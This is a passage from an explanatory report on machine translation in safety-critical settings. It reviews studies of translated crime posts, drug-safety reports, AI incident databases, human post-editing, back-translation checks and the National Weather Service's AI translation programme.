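Mischinger and colleagues then tested whether programs could still sort the posts after GPT-4 had translated them. One program sorted Spanish and German posts by type of crime. Another looked for posts with malicious links or files in all five languages. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision (*P*, the share of the program's labels that are correct) and recall (*R*, the share of the posts it should have labelled that it found):

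F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

| Task | Original language | English translation |
|---|---|---|
| Type of crime, Spanish | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Type of crime, German | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Malicious links or files, five languages | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Translation made almost no difference. (A summary box in the paper swaps the Spanish and German results.) But the scores are less impressive than they look. About two-thirds of the posts in the third task were malicious, so a program that labeled every post malicious would score 0.80. In the first task, most German posts belonged to none of the crime types.

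The program for crime types also works from keywords and, like the averaged word vectors in the Spanish study, would not detect that a translation had swapped the attacker and the victim. The results are good evidence that translation preserves a post's topic, but they provide little evidence about whether it preserves who did what to whom.

People could sort the translations too. One of the researchers labelled 300 posts translated from each language and agreed with the native-speaking annotators on 89.6 percent of the Spanish posts and 96.3 percent of the German ones. Mischinger and colleagues attributed the disagreements to ambiguous posts rather than translation. For example, the native speakers labelled a request for a tool to send large volumes of MSN emails as spam, while the researcher reading the English labelled it as malware. Ambiguity is a plausible explanation, but it would be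 more convincing if other native speakers had labelled the same 600 posts, to show how much disagreement occurs without translation.

Labelling by an LLM reduced accuracy far more than translation did. Human annotators found 61 posts about identity theft, while GPT-4 found between 162 and 183, depending on the set-up. The annotators had disagreed with each other about roughly a third of those posts. In the best set-up, which used the original language, GPT-4 also labelled 223 posts about malware or bots as "none". An agency that relied on it would have reported almost three times as much identity theft as the annotators found, and too little malware. Training the keyword program on GPT-4's labels instead of human ones lowered its Spanish score to 0.61, with or without translation.

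Translating a text before a program analyzes it can make the program's output more accurate. In *Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry* (2025), an LLM extracted clues from Korean notes of interviews with psychiatric patients. The original notes did not support 30.2 percent of the clues it extracted from the Korean text, compared with 13.4 percent of those it extracted from an English translation, probably because the model was better at English. But the translation also introduced some errors. In one case, it changed "mother" to "grandmother", and the wrong relative appeared in the clues.

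### Catching an invented drug name

Drug makers must collect reports of suspected side effects from around the world. In *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024) used an LLM to turn Japanese reports into English accounts for safety staff at the drug maker GSK. They fine-tuned mt5-xl, an older open model, on GSK's past reports in four languages and a contractor's English versions of them.

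They also built "guardrails", automatic checks on what goes into the model and what comes out. The most important one looks for drug names that are in only one of the two texts:

1. The software searches the Japanese report for every drug name in GSK's in-house dictionary. It does the same for side effects, using MedDRA, a standard list of medical terms.
2. It searches the English output in the same way.
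3. It counts a drug's brand name and generic name as a match.
4. It compares the two lists. If a name is on one list but not the other, the report leaves the normal process until a person or another program has resolved the mismatch.

The software passes a report only if the Japanese text and the English translation name the same drugs. A drug that appears only in the English was invented or mistranslated, and one that appears only in the Japanese was omitted or mistranslated. For example, if the Japanese report names only a vaccine and the English adds a painkiller, the software stops the report. Hakim and colleagues want the software to do this before a person reviews the text, because a reviewer who corrects a false drug name may later remember it as true.

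The model clearly needed checking. Safety experts compared its translations of 210 reports with corrected human versions and marked each kind of error that occurred at least once:

| Finding | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Wrong or missing side effect, or wrong outcome | 71% |
| Wrong date or time | 64% |
| Wrong drug name or drug information | 60% |
| Wrong dosage | 16% |
| Clinically accurate overall | 35% |

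(The paper's text gives slightly lower figures for the first three.) In an earlier pilot, an expert had found 16 of 20 translations acceptable, which suggests that 20 documents are too few to justify approving a system.

The contractor's translations were also unreliable. Bilingual experts judged only 125 of the 210 correct. The model was trained on similar translations, which had been in GSK's database for years. An organisation that switches to MT may therefore be replacing one unknown error rate with another.

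Hakim and colleagues tested the drug-name check on 20 of the 210 reports, and it caught every drug name the model had invented. The sample is too small to justify the paper's claim that guardrails eliminate such errors. Even if those reports had contained 20 invented names, a check that misses one in ten would have a 12 percent chance of catching them all.

The check does not recognise misspelled names, so the lists still match if the English text spells a drug correctly in one place and wrongly in another. It would also pass a translation that confused the suspected drug with another the patient was taking, because both names would be on both lists. The check is less useful for side effects, since it found many mismatches even in the human translations. Hakim and colleagues suggest this is because many side effects have names made of ordinary words.

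Two other checks look for signs of trouble without identifying a specific error. One measures how far a document is from past reports, to keep out texts that are not drug-safety reports at all. It ranked a genuine report and an unrelated text in the right order about 80 percent of the time. The other highlights words about which the model was unsure. For each word or fragment, the software computes the entropy of the model's probabilities *p*, which is high when many candidates seemed about equally likely:

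*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

Translations that the experts judged clinically accurate had higher average entropy than inaccurate ones, so the model was more confident when it was wrong. Hakim and colleagues still see entropy as a useful signal, but a reviewer who skipped the reports with little highlighting would miss many of the worst translations.

*Scientific Reports* published the study in July 2025 as *The need for guardrails with large language models in pharmacovigilance*. A 2026 review, *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, lists it among six studies of guardrails and support systems and treats it as a position paper. There seems to be no larger test of the drug-name check, and no test of the same task with a current LLM, which would probably make far fewer errors.

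Security analysts could use the same kind of check. CVE numbers, web addresses and version numbers should be identical in the original and the translation, so software could compare them without a dictionary. This check would have caught the altered address of Espreso, but not the mistranslated sentence that made the attacker the victim.

### Databases of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI systems, was entirely in English until 2022. That August, McGregor and Varela (2022) announced in *Multilingual Incident Reporting* that the database would accept reports in 133 languages and machine-translate them into English and Spanish. They had tested translation between those two languages and found the results "interpretable, but awkward and inconsistent". They did not publish an error rate or describe any tests of the other languages.

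McGregor and Varela acknowledged the risk of mistranslation, describing how Google's camera translation had turned the title of a book by South Korea's first culture minister into an obscenity. They listed five precautions: label machine translations, link to the original, let readers report and correct errors, test a language pair before offering it, and build a community that can deal with problems. The link to the original is especially valuable because it lets readers check a report they doubt. The AI Incident Database's *Database Roadmap* lists report translation as still in development.

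Many users of the data never see the reports. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* presents a tracker in which an LLM sorts 1,600 incidents from the database by risk, cause, harm and severity. If a translation makes an injury sound like a near miss, the error could end up in a severity chart, where readers can't see the wording that might have revealed it.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds AI incidents in the news. Until November 2024, the monitor worked from English articles without any translation, according to the OECD's *Event Registry data*. It found incidents with 89 percent precision and 90 percent recall, but its F1 score for the type of harm was only 57 percent.

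According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor now uses two OpenAI models to decide whether an event is an incident. A third writes a title and summary from three news articles and fills in details such as the harm and its severity. The documentation does not mention the articles' languages or translation, and the OECD has apparently published no error rate by language.

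In December 2026, the OECD's incident monitor, *AIM*, listed AI-generated English summaries of events in South Korea, Taiwan, Vietnam and China, which evidently involved some translation. One of them, on new Chinese securities rules, explains the term 老鼠仓 (literally "rat warehouse") as "illegal insider trading". The term usually refers to fund managers who trade for themselves ahead of their own fund, which Chinese law treats as a separate offence from insider trading. The event still fits the monitor's broad category of economic harm, but the error could mislead a lawyer searching for insider trading cases. When an LLM summarises a Chinese article directly in English, readers also have no full translation to compare with the original.

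The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) uses the monitor's data to track how coverage of 14 themes rises and falls. If the models process some languages less accurately than others, part of any difference between countries could come from the models rather than the incidents.

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds official reports to these voluntary and press-based collections. Under its *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), providers of high-risk AI systems must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the member state where it occurred, within 15 days of learning of it. A company whose product causes serious incidents in Finland and Greece therefore has to report to two authorities that work in different languages.

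The rules specify whom to notify and by when, but not how those authorities will read each other's reports. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a consultation on how to apply Article 73. A common template could reduce the amount of free text that needs translating. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026. Nobody appears to have published an error rate for translations of these reports. The EU has its own machine translation service, which could at least help authorities avoid the confidentiality problem that Ranade and colleagues faced.

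Translation errors can also keep an incident from being reported at all. A provider in another country may first learn of an incident from a customer's complaint in Finnish or Greek. If the machine translation makes an injury sound like a minor fault, the provider may not realise there is anything to report.

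## What human post-editing catches and misses

A company that doubts the machine translation of a complaint can ask a person to correct it before anyone relies on it. How much this helps depends on how thoroughly the person edits and which languages they can read.

In light post-editing, the editor fixes only what would mislead or confuse a reader. In full post-editing, the editor brings the text up to the standard of a good human translation. Suppose a Spanish draft of an advisory translates "firewall" as "pared de fuego" (wall of fire) and omits a "not" from the original. An editor doing light post-editing restores the "not" but may leave "pared de fuego", since most administrators would work out what it means. An editor doing full post-editing corrects both. Light post-editing is cheaper, but it is likely to leave wrong terms whose meaning readers can guess.

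A bilingual editor can compare the translation with the original sentence by sentence. A security specialist or doctor who can't read the target language has to rely on indirect evidence, such as a quality score or a back-translation (the output translated back into the source language). An organisation might call either check human review, but only the bilingual editor reads the text the public will see.

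### Subject experts and translators edit the same texts

Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared two kinds of bilingual editor. They translated English abstracts of research papers on language technology into French with DeepL, Systran and eTranslation, the EU's own service. Sixteen language-technology experts and four people with a background in translation then edited the output, without being told which system had produced it. The paper calls the second group "translators", although it included students and professors as well as professionals. The editors were asked to produce a text fit for a French-language journal, which amounts to full post-editing.

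The two groups produced 337 edited abstracts. The researchers marked errors by hand in the 24 texts that both groups had edited.

| Version | Terminology errors per text |
|---|---|
| DeepL, unedited | 4.5 |
| Systran, unedited | 6.0 |
| eTranslation, unedited | 8.1 |
| Edited by translators | 2.6 |
| Edited by experts | 1.6 |

Both groups left fewer wrong terms than the best system produced, and the experts left fewer than the translators. The researchers also recorded what happened to each machine error. The percentages below, calculated from their counts, are shares of all the machine errors each group faced.

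| | Experts | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors corrected | 255 (72%) | 194 (54%) |
| Machine errors changed but still wrong | 30 (8%) | 33 (9%) |
| Machine errors left alone | 68 (19%) | 131 (37%) |
| New errors in text that was right | 33 | 26 |
| Errors in the finished texts | 131 | 190 |

The translators left more than a third of the machine's errors untouched. Minder and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the translators edited less than the experts: translators learn to make only necessary changes, or these translators lacked the knowledge to recognise the errors. The second seems more likely to explain the wrong terms they left in, because the instructions asked for publishable text. The experts caught more errors but also made more unnecessary changes, and they introduced a quarter of the errors in their finished texts.

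The paper also concludes that the experts made more content-transfer errors, such as omissions and distortions, while the translators made more language errors, a category that includes wrong terms. This comparison seems to be based on each type's share of a group's errors. Since the experts made fewer errors overall, they may not have made many more content errors than the translators.

Omissions were the experts' third most common error but were not in the top ten for the translators or any of the three systems, so the experts probably cut most of the missing material themselves. An author's cuts to an abstract may do no harm, but an expert who trims an advisory could remove the phrase "only if remote access is enabled", and the administrator would then misjudge which machines are at risk.

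### Choosing an editor

These results favour a bilingual specialist over a translator who doesn't know the field, but less strongly than the totals suggest. The researchers encouraged the experts to edit their own papers, so many of them already knew what each sentence meant. A security specialist who edits another company's advisory doesn't have that advantage. The translators' results come from only four people, and all the critical errors left after editing were in one text edited by one of them.

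The experts could also read French, and 13 of the 16 were native speakers. The study therefore does not support having an English-speaking engineer approve a French translation.

For a security advisory, it would be sensible to have a bilingual specialist correct the terms and a translator check the result against the original for omissions and distortions. Minder and colleagues did not test this combination. If an organisation can afford only one editor, the specialist looks like the better choice, provided they compare every sentence with the source instead of rewriting from memory.

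Both groups left errors in the text they post-edited. On the MQM scale described earlier, with the same penalty points, the unedited translations averaged 61.7, the translators' versions 77.9 and the experts' versions 87.2. All three are below the threshold of 97.2 that Lommel and colleagues suggested for a forum where users help each other. That threshold may be a little too high for this comparison, because the French annotators used a detailed list of error types and may have marked more strictly.

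The improvement would have been easy to miss in the COMET scores, which rose by only 0.8 points after the experts' editing and 0.7 after the translators', in a comparison of all 337 edited texts. An organisation that judged its editors by this score could conclude that paying them was a waste of money.

A better draft did not guarantee a better final text. DeepL's raw output scored highest, but after editing, Systran's texts averaged 89.7 and DeepL's averaged 84.5. Editors may check a smooth draft less carefully. The difference could also be due to chance, since only 24 texts were divided among three systems.

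### Time saved and errors left

The best evidence on how much time post-editing saves comes from Brewster and colleagues, who found that correcting GPT-4o's draft translations of care instructions took less than half as long as translating from scratch. But the graders' ratings of the corrected versions were averages, so they don't show how many dangerous errors the editors missed. Minder and colleagues also timed their editors but discarded the figures because they could not tell whether people had taken breaks.

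The saving shrinks when the draft needs a lot of work, as GPT-4o's did in Armenian. Legal text may also need heavy editing. For the thesis *Quality and usability of free online machine translation tools*, Ziobro (2026) asked six professional translators to mark and correct errors in an English legal text that DeepL and ChatGPT had translated into Polish. They had most difficulty with terminology, phrases copied too literally from English, and style. Ziobro concludes that the raw output tends to be inadequate for legal use.

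Speed also affects what a reviewer finds. The hurried WMT annotators in the study by Popov and colleagues missed most of the errors that slower linguists found. They were marking errors instead of correcting them, but an editor who skims fluent text is likely to have the same problem. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that involved planting critical errors in a security advisory and counting how many of them bilingual editors caught, though it would be fairly inexpensive to run.

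### Approving a translation without reading it

Many organisations have no bilingual editor available, so someone who knows only the source language decides whether to send the translation. Researchers have tested several ways to help that person.

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, studied 65 doctors who knew no Chinese. Each doctor saw 28 sentences from real discharge instructions with Google's Chinese translations and decided whether to give each translation to a patient, then decided again with help. Thirty saw a label from a quality estimation program, such as "The meaning of the translation is consistent with the source". The other 35 saw Google's translation of the Chinese back into English. Bilingual doctors had already judged whether each translation was adequate and how much harm it could do.

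The researchers scored each decision by confidence, penalizing confident mistakes more than hesitant ones. By this measure, quality labels helped more than back-translation. The average score rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with the labels, but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translation.

For the dangerous translations, however, doctors did better with the back-translation than with the label. One sentence told patients to take two antibiotics, with doses and times. Among doctors who had the back-translation, 94 percent correctly withheld the Chinese version, compared with 53 percent of those who had the label. For a sentence about surgeons draining a knee, the figures were 91 and 37 percent.

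The labels failed here because the program often failed to flag dangerous translations. Of nine translations with at least a moderate risk of harm, it gave only two its worst label and rated two others fully consistent with the source. Back-translation let the doctors see for themselves that something was wrong. It may also have made them more suspicious in general, since they did worse than the other group on adequate translations.

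Yet the doctors trusted the quality estimation labels more. Asked how confident they would be using each aid at work, they gave quality estimation an average of 2.6 out of 5 and back-translation 1.6. A hospital that chose between the two by asking its doctors would probably have chosen quality estimation, which let more dangerous errors through. The systems are now old, and the researchers deliberately picked sentences likely to cause trouble, so the percentages do not describe ordinary instructions in 2026.

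### Four kinds of help compared

A later experiment added newer aids. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, recruited 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish and counted the answers of 72. Each person judged whether 20 Spanish translations of sentences about COVID-19 were safe to share with a neighbour. Ten were good enough and ten needed a bilingual check, according to bilingual annotators. Participants decided first without help, then with one of four aids:

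- Error highlights: a quality estimation program coloured suspect words in the Spanish.
- LLM explanation: Llama 3, an open model, assessed the translation in fewer than three sentences.
- Back-translation: participants saw the Spanish turned back into English.
- Question table: participants saw questions about the original, with answers taken from the original and from the back-translation.

The last column of the table gives what the researchers call over-reliance, the share of all decisions that participants changed from right to wrong after seeing the aid.

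| Help | Good translations approved | Bad translations held back | Right decisions changed to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 50.9% | not applicable |
| Error highlights | 75.3% | 54.6% | 10.0% |
| LLM explanation | 70.9% | 68.1% | 13.3% |
| Back-translation | 80.5% | 62.2% | 7.2% |
| Question table | 84.8% | 68.7% | 7.8% |

Without help, people were about as good as chance at detecting bad translations. Highlighting errors made little difference, because participants couldn't read the marked words. One participant called it "pointless" to learn that a word was wrong without learning what it meant. The question table worked best, though overall it was not significantly better than back-translation. People who used it would still have shared almost a third of the bad translations.

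The LLM's explanations caused the most over-reliance, with 48 cases. In 31 of them, the person rejected a good translation that they had first approved, which takes extra time but misleads nobody. In the other 17, the person made the more dangerous change of approving a bad translation they had first held back. That happened 16 times each with highlights and back-translation, and 12 times with the question table. Participants rated the explanations and back-translation equally helpful.

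Ki and colleagues created their bad translations by inserting errors into human translations, and real machine translation errors may be easier or harder to spot. The explanations came from a 2024 model, and a current LLM would probably give better ones. The experiment also included only people who could read the original. Translating a Portuguese advisory back into English would not help an administrator in Brazil who reads no English.

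### Asking questions of a translation

The question table came from software that the same researchers describe separately. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, check a translation in five steps:

1. An LLM lists the individual facts in the source sentence, and a second program discards any that the sentence contradicts.
2. Another LLM writes questions about those facts.
3. The same LLM answers the questions from the source sentence.
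4. It answers them again from a back-translation of the output.
5. The software compares each pair of answers.

Suppose an advisory tells users not to restart a server before they install a patch, and the translation drops the "not". One question might be "When should users restart the server?" The answer from the original is "after installing the patch", but the answer from the back-translation is "before installing the patch". Unlike a single quality score, these answers let a person who cannot read the translation see the contradiction and how it would affect readers.

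The software can also produce a score, which is the average similarity of the answers over *N* questions:

score = (similarity₁ + similarity₂ + … + similarity*N*) ÷ *N*

The score separated trivial from serious errors well when the errors were planted in five languages. When calculated from shared words, it averaged 0.815 for misspellings and 0.496 for changes of meaning. The gap was much smaller for real errors in biomedical translations, with scores of 0.736 for passages with only neutral errors and 0.688 for those with a critical one.

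The researchers then simulated decisions to accept or reject these biomedical translations, with any major or critical error as grounds for rejection. Their score led to the right decision 75.8 percent of the time, compared with 60 to 69 percent for other automatic scores. But a cruder rule, which rejected a translation only if more than five answers differed, was right 74.2 percent of the time. The software generated an average of 3.4 questions per passage, so that rule probably accepted almost every translation. Most of the translations were evidently acceptable, and the score did little better than accepting them all. The contradictions that the software shows to a person seem more useful than its decisions to accept or reject.

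### How back-translation hides an error

Both back-translation and the question table depend on errors surviving the journey back into the source language. These invented examples show how that can fail:

| English original | Spanish output | Back-translation | Spanish is | Looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke the key and issue a new one | Revoque la tecla y emita una nueva | Revoke the key and issue a new one | Wrong | Right |
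| The firewall blocks the connection | La pared de fuego bloquea la conexión | The firewall blocks the connection | Wrong | Right |
| Report phishing | Informe de la suplantación de identidad | Report identity theft | Right | Wrong |

The first row translates "key" as "tecla" (a keyboard key) instead of "clave" (a cryptographic key). Because English uses "key" for both, even a perfect back-translation matches the original and hides the error, while the Spanish-speaking administrator reads an instruction to revoke a keyboard key.

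In the firewall example, as with the medical leaflets, a good system may infer the intended meaning and repair the error. The better it is at this, the more such errors it will hide. The phishing example is a false alarm, because an accepted Spanish term is translated back into English as a related term. An editor who "corrected" the Spanish could make a good translation worse.

Mehandru and colleagues acknowledge that back-translation can hide errors in this way. In *AskQE*, Ki and colleagues assume that a high-quality system is unlikely to hide errors and will at worst make the check too cautious. This assumption may be reasonable for doses and dates, but it is doubtful for technical terms. For the first example, the software might generate the question "What should the administrator revoke?", and the answer from both texts would be "the key".

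One way to avoid the problem is to answer the questions directly from the Spanish text. The researchers tried a version of this and found that it separated minor from critical errors less well than translating the text into English first. Their models worked mainly in English, so a current multilingual LLM might do better. A simpler safeguard for known terms is a glossary check, which would detect that "clave" is missing.

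### The US rule on human review

In American health care, some of these choices are a matter of law. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programs that receive federal money, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule in 2024 that applies it to translation. The wording is in the government's online code of regulations, under eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*. A provider that uses machine translation must have a qualified human translator review it if any one of these conditions holds:

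- The text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Discharge instructions will usually meet at least two of these. eCFR's *Definitions* requires a qualified translator to have demonstrated proficiency in both written languages and to be able to translate accurately, impartially and without additions or omissions, using any specialised vocabulary the text needs. A doctor who approves a Chinese leaflet from its back-translation does not meet that standard, and neither does an LLM. The rule sets no minimum reviewing time and no limit on remaining errors, so a hospital could comply with a hurried review that leaves many errors in place.

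The translation requirement survived a recent court case. On 22 October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule, but only insofar as they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. According to a June notice in the Federal Register (2026), the other provisions remain in force. The government's online text, which is not an official legal edition, still contained the requirement on 20 July 2026. Three days later, HHS announced an end to liability for unintentional discrimination under a different law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. The announcement does not mention Section 1557 or translation.

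The rule covers health programs, so it does not apply to a software company's security advisories. Its three conditions would still be a good test for advisories, most of which would meet the condition about technical language.

### When a warning cannot wait

Human review can delay an urgent warning. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, an administrator may be better off with an imperfect translation now than a corrected one tomorrow. The editing itself can be quick, as it was for most of the care instructions, but finding qualified people for every language at once in the middle of the night often takes longer.

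An agency can shorten the job by first reviewing the sentences where a mistranslation would do the most harm. In a 30-sentence advisory, perhaps six specify which versions are affected, what to do and what to avoid. At a steady pace, checking those six takes a fifth of the time needed for all 30. The editor should pick them from the original, because the translation may have left out an instruction.

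An agency can also assign its few reviewers to the languages the machine translates worst. In the Seattle study, review before release would have prevented far more harm in Somali than in Spanish. Poor drafts take longest to correct, though, so translating the warning from scratch may be just as quick for some languages. The Seattle results come from one older system, so an agency should repeat the comparison with its own system before relying on this ranking of languages.

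The remaining option is to publish first and review afterwards, which federal guidance allows for health care in emergencies. According to *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter to providers from the HHS Office for Civil Rights, a paramedic with no other language help may reasonably use machine translation, but a qualified translator must check it "as soon as practicable". For texts that do not require review, the letter recommends warning patients that the translation may contain errors.

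Reviewing a translation after publication works well for a web page, because the publisher can correct it for everyone who hasn't read it yet. It helps much less with a text message that people have already acted on, unless the publisher sends them a correction. A general warning about errors also has limited value, because readers can't tell from it which line to doubt.

Some of the review can happen before any emergency. Most of the Seattle instructions consisted of template text, and many advisories repeat standard sentences, such as an instruction to update to a certain version. A bilingual specialist could approve translations of those sentences once. When a new flaw appears, only the sentences specific to it would need a translator.

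## Translation systems in public use and their recorded failures

The US National Weather Service does much of its human review of translations before an emergency. Bilingual staff correct them during the year, and software stores the corrected sentences. When a storm comes, the system reuses those sentences and translates the rest itself, so some warnings reach the public before anyone has checked them.

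### How the weather service trained its system

Before automation, bilingual forecasters translated in addition to their regular duties. In San Juan, Puerto Rico, translating one hurricane advisory took 45 minutes to an hour. Bozeman (2024) writes in *How the NWS is Training Artificial Intelligence to Address Language Accessibility Gaps* that a translated tornado warning "does no good if it takes 15 min to translate".

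Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues (2025), in *From Binary to Bilingual*, describe how the weather service sped this up. It first tried a Google system in 2021, then chose Lilt, a Californian company whose neural system learns from corrections while people make them. In a nine-month pilot, San Juan's forecasters used it for three hurricane products. They started from English and Spanish texts of the 2017–2020 seasons and worked like this:

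1. The system drafts a translation of a sentence.
2. A forecaster corrects it, and after each correction the system recalculates the rest of the sentence.
3. A second person refines the sentence and marks it as reviewed.
4. The system learns from the reviewed sentence and stores it.
5. When exactly the same English sentence comes up again, the software inserts the stored translation.

The last step saves a lot of work because forecasts are so repetitive. But it also repeats any mistake that the reviewers missed.

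The old human translations needed cleaning before Lilt could train a national Spanish model on them. Lilt's linguists found more than 9,000 problems, such as outdated terms and inconsistent phrasing, in about 44,000 sentences. They also wrote about 200 artificial sentences with slots for days, temperatures and wind speeds, and drew up a glossary. San Juan's forecasters had always called a thunderstorm a "tronada", a word that Cubans and Mexicans did not recognise, so the glossary now prescribes "tormenta eléctrica" or "tormenta".

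Translators and bilingual meteorologists still correct a selection of forecasts from different seasons, regions and types of hazard to keep the models up to date. Urgent warnings do not go through this review. Lilt's Instant Translate tool uses stored sentences where it finds an exact match and generates the rest.

The National Weather Service states in *Public Information Statement 24-13* (2026) that it does not review every Spanish hurricane product before release. Each product carries a disclaimer in Spanish that warns of possible errors and omissions and refers readers in doubt to the English text. The English text can help a bilingual broadcaster, but not the people who need the translation because they cannot read English.

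### What "above 95%" measures

In an article by Yoksoulian (2026) for the University of Illinois, Trujillo-Falcón says the AI system completes a translation that used to take up to an hour "in 5 to 7 minutes for some NWS products, with accuracy scores above 95%". These figures match the results of the San Juan pilot:

| | Hurricane public advisory | Tropical Weather Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Time before Lilt | 45–60 minutes | 10–30 minutes |
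| Time in 2022 | 10–15 minutes | 2–5 minutes |
| Time in 2023 | 5–7 minutes | 2–3 minutes |
| Score before training (estimated) | 65% | 65% |
| Score in 2022 | 95% | 95% |
| Score in 2023 | 99% | 99% |

A forecaster using Lilt needed five to seven minutes to produce a corrected translation. The fully automatic process takes about one minute, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk.

The score is Lilt's Word Prediction Accuracy, which measures how closely the words the system predicted match the words the person chose. Like HTER, it gives a dropped "not" no more weight than a change of style. It can also rise when a forecaster in a hurry accepts a bad suggestion.

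Stored translations may also make the system look more accurate than it is. Bozeman reports that San Juan's forecasters changed only 1 percent of the words. In the accompanying chart for 2022, the system appears to have generated another 3 percent correctly, and nearly all the rest appears to have come from stored translations. If that reading is correct, forecasters had to change about a quarter of the words the system generated.

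The score doesn't apply to the automatic warnings. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues state that Lilt does not calculate it for Instant Translate, because no person edits that output.

The weather service has therefore built a check of its own. A second system, without any weather training, translates each product back into English, and software compares the result with the original. The paper illustrates the scoring with the phrase "Tropical Weather Outlook":

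| | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the preferred human translation? | Yes | No |
| Back-translation | Perspective on Weather Conditions in the Tropics | Tropical weather forecast |
| TER (lower is better) | 200% | 33% |
| COMET (higher is better) | 0.723 | 0.942 |

The Spanish output matched the human translation word for word but scored far worse than the French output, which differed from its human translation. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues chose the phrase to show how the metrics behave, and they acknowledge that some metrics work badly on short texts. But many of the most important lines in a warning are short. Reviewers using a dashboard built on these scores could spend their time checking good translations and miss bad ones.

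Visitors to the translation website can also rate each product with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The paper leaves the analysis of those ratings and a full description of the dashboard to later work. It gives no error rate for the automatic translations.

### Errors the weather service recorded

Bozeman lists eight errors under the heading "Blooper Reel":

| English | Translated as | Language |
|---|---|---|
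| Watch (an official alert) | Clock or wristwatch | Spanish |
| Snow accumulations | Snow accusations | Spanish |
| Rain showers | Bathroom showers | Spanish |
| Trough (of low pressure) | Trough for farm animals | Spanish |
| Small craft (boats) | Small pieces of art | Chinese |
| Tornado warning | Torpedo warning | Chinese |
| Waterspout | Tornado | Chinese |
| Weather spotter | Sounder or trained detective | Chinese |

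These are literal translations, the usual kind of error with specialized terms. The torpedo and bathroom shower errors date from before the system had learned weather vocabulary, but the clock error still occurred "occasionally".

Most of the eight are too silly to deceive anyone, though a reader who sees "hurricane clock" may not realise it is an official alert. But where "waterspout" became "tornado", a Chinese reader would have no reason to doubt the word and might shelter from the wrong hazard. A blooper reel is also a poor place to look for dangerous errors, because a wrong county or a missing "not" isn't funny, and staff who don't read Chinese would probably never notice it.

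### Who gets the translations

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the programme in January 2026. According to its report, *Weather Safety* (2026), the weather service translates forecasts, watches and warnings into Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Samoan. The National Hurricane Center and about a quarter of the service's forecast offices were taking part as of December 2025. MeriTalk puts the number of offices at 36, while the 2026 poster by Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues puts it at 31. The poster also mentions "up to 12 languages", which is hard to reconcile with GAO's five.

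The programme's priority languages for 2026 also include Arabic, Haitian Creole, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Somali. Good results in Spanish may not carry over to these languages, as the Seattle hospital study showed for Somali.

Even the Spanish service is partly experimental. In March 2026, only the outlooks and public advisories for the Atlantic were fully operational. The Spanish advisories for the eastern Pacific were still experimental, and the National Weather Service is collecting comments on them until 30 November 2027. Its *Public Information Statement 25-34* (2026) sets the same terms for the central Pacific and for storms that have moved inland, again without full review.

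The translations are also hard to find. GAO told Congress that they are not on the weather service's main website or its local forecast pages, so people have to go to a separate site and work through several drop-down menus. Someone who reads no English is unlikely to find that site during a storm.

### Three weeks without translations

The weather service's contract with Lilt ran out at the end of March 2025, and the service stopped all automatic translation on 1 April. Kemp (2025) reported in *National Weather Service pauses severe weather alerts in Spanish and other languages* that the service's radio network would also stop broadcasting the Spanish products. Emergency managers in King County, which includes Seattle, had relied on the translations to help meet a state law on multilingual alerts and now had to organise their own.

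The renewal was delayed by a new policy at the weather service's parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), that required a department-level review of every contract above $100,000. NOAA announced on 24 April that the contract was back in force, and expected translations to resume by 28 April, according to Eos' *Weather alert translations on hold until further notice* (2025). Kemp's sources inside NOAA had said that the agency would have to seek new bids after 30 days, so NOAA was within about a week of a much longer gap. Members of Congress later wrote that the lapse had exposed "the vulnerabilities in the current system" (Office of Rep. Barragán, *Letter to NWS re Language Access in Weather Alerts and Forecasts*, 2025).

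The new contract may do more damage than the gap did. Nextgov's *National Weather Service's AI translation project lacks long-term plan, watchdog says* (2026) quotes GAO's finding that the annual contract amount fell from about $1 million to $600,000. The agency could not start on new languages before April 2026, and it has limited ability to improve the existing models. If a reviewer finds "watch" translated as "clock" again, the correction may take longer to reach the public.

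The weather service spent only about $2.7 million on the project in fiscal years 2022 to 2025, or roughly ten cents for each of the 26 million people in the country with limited English. It requested no money for 2026 because it was waiting for guidance on President Trump's order making English the official language.

GAO found a plan for expanding the translations, but it had not been updated for the long term and lacked measurable goals, resource needs and a description of the obstacles. GAO recommended a long-term plan that includes all three, and NOAA agreed to write it. A target error rate for unreviewed warnings would be an obvious goal.

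### Alerts translated in advance

The weather service doesn't use AI for the Spanish emergency alerts it sends to mobile phones. Carriers' systems cannot display some Spanish characters, so the agency worked with other federal bodies on fixed templates that avoid them.

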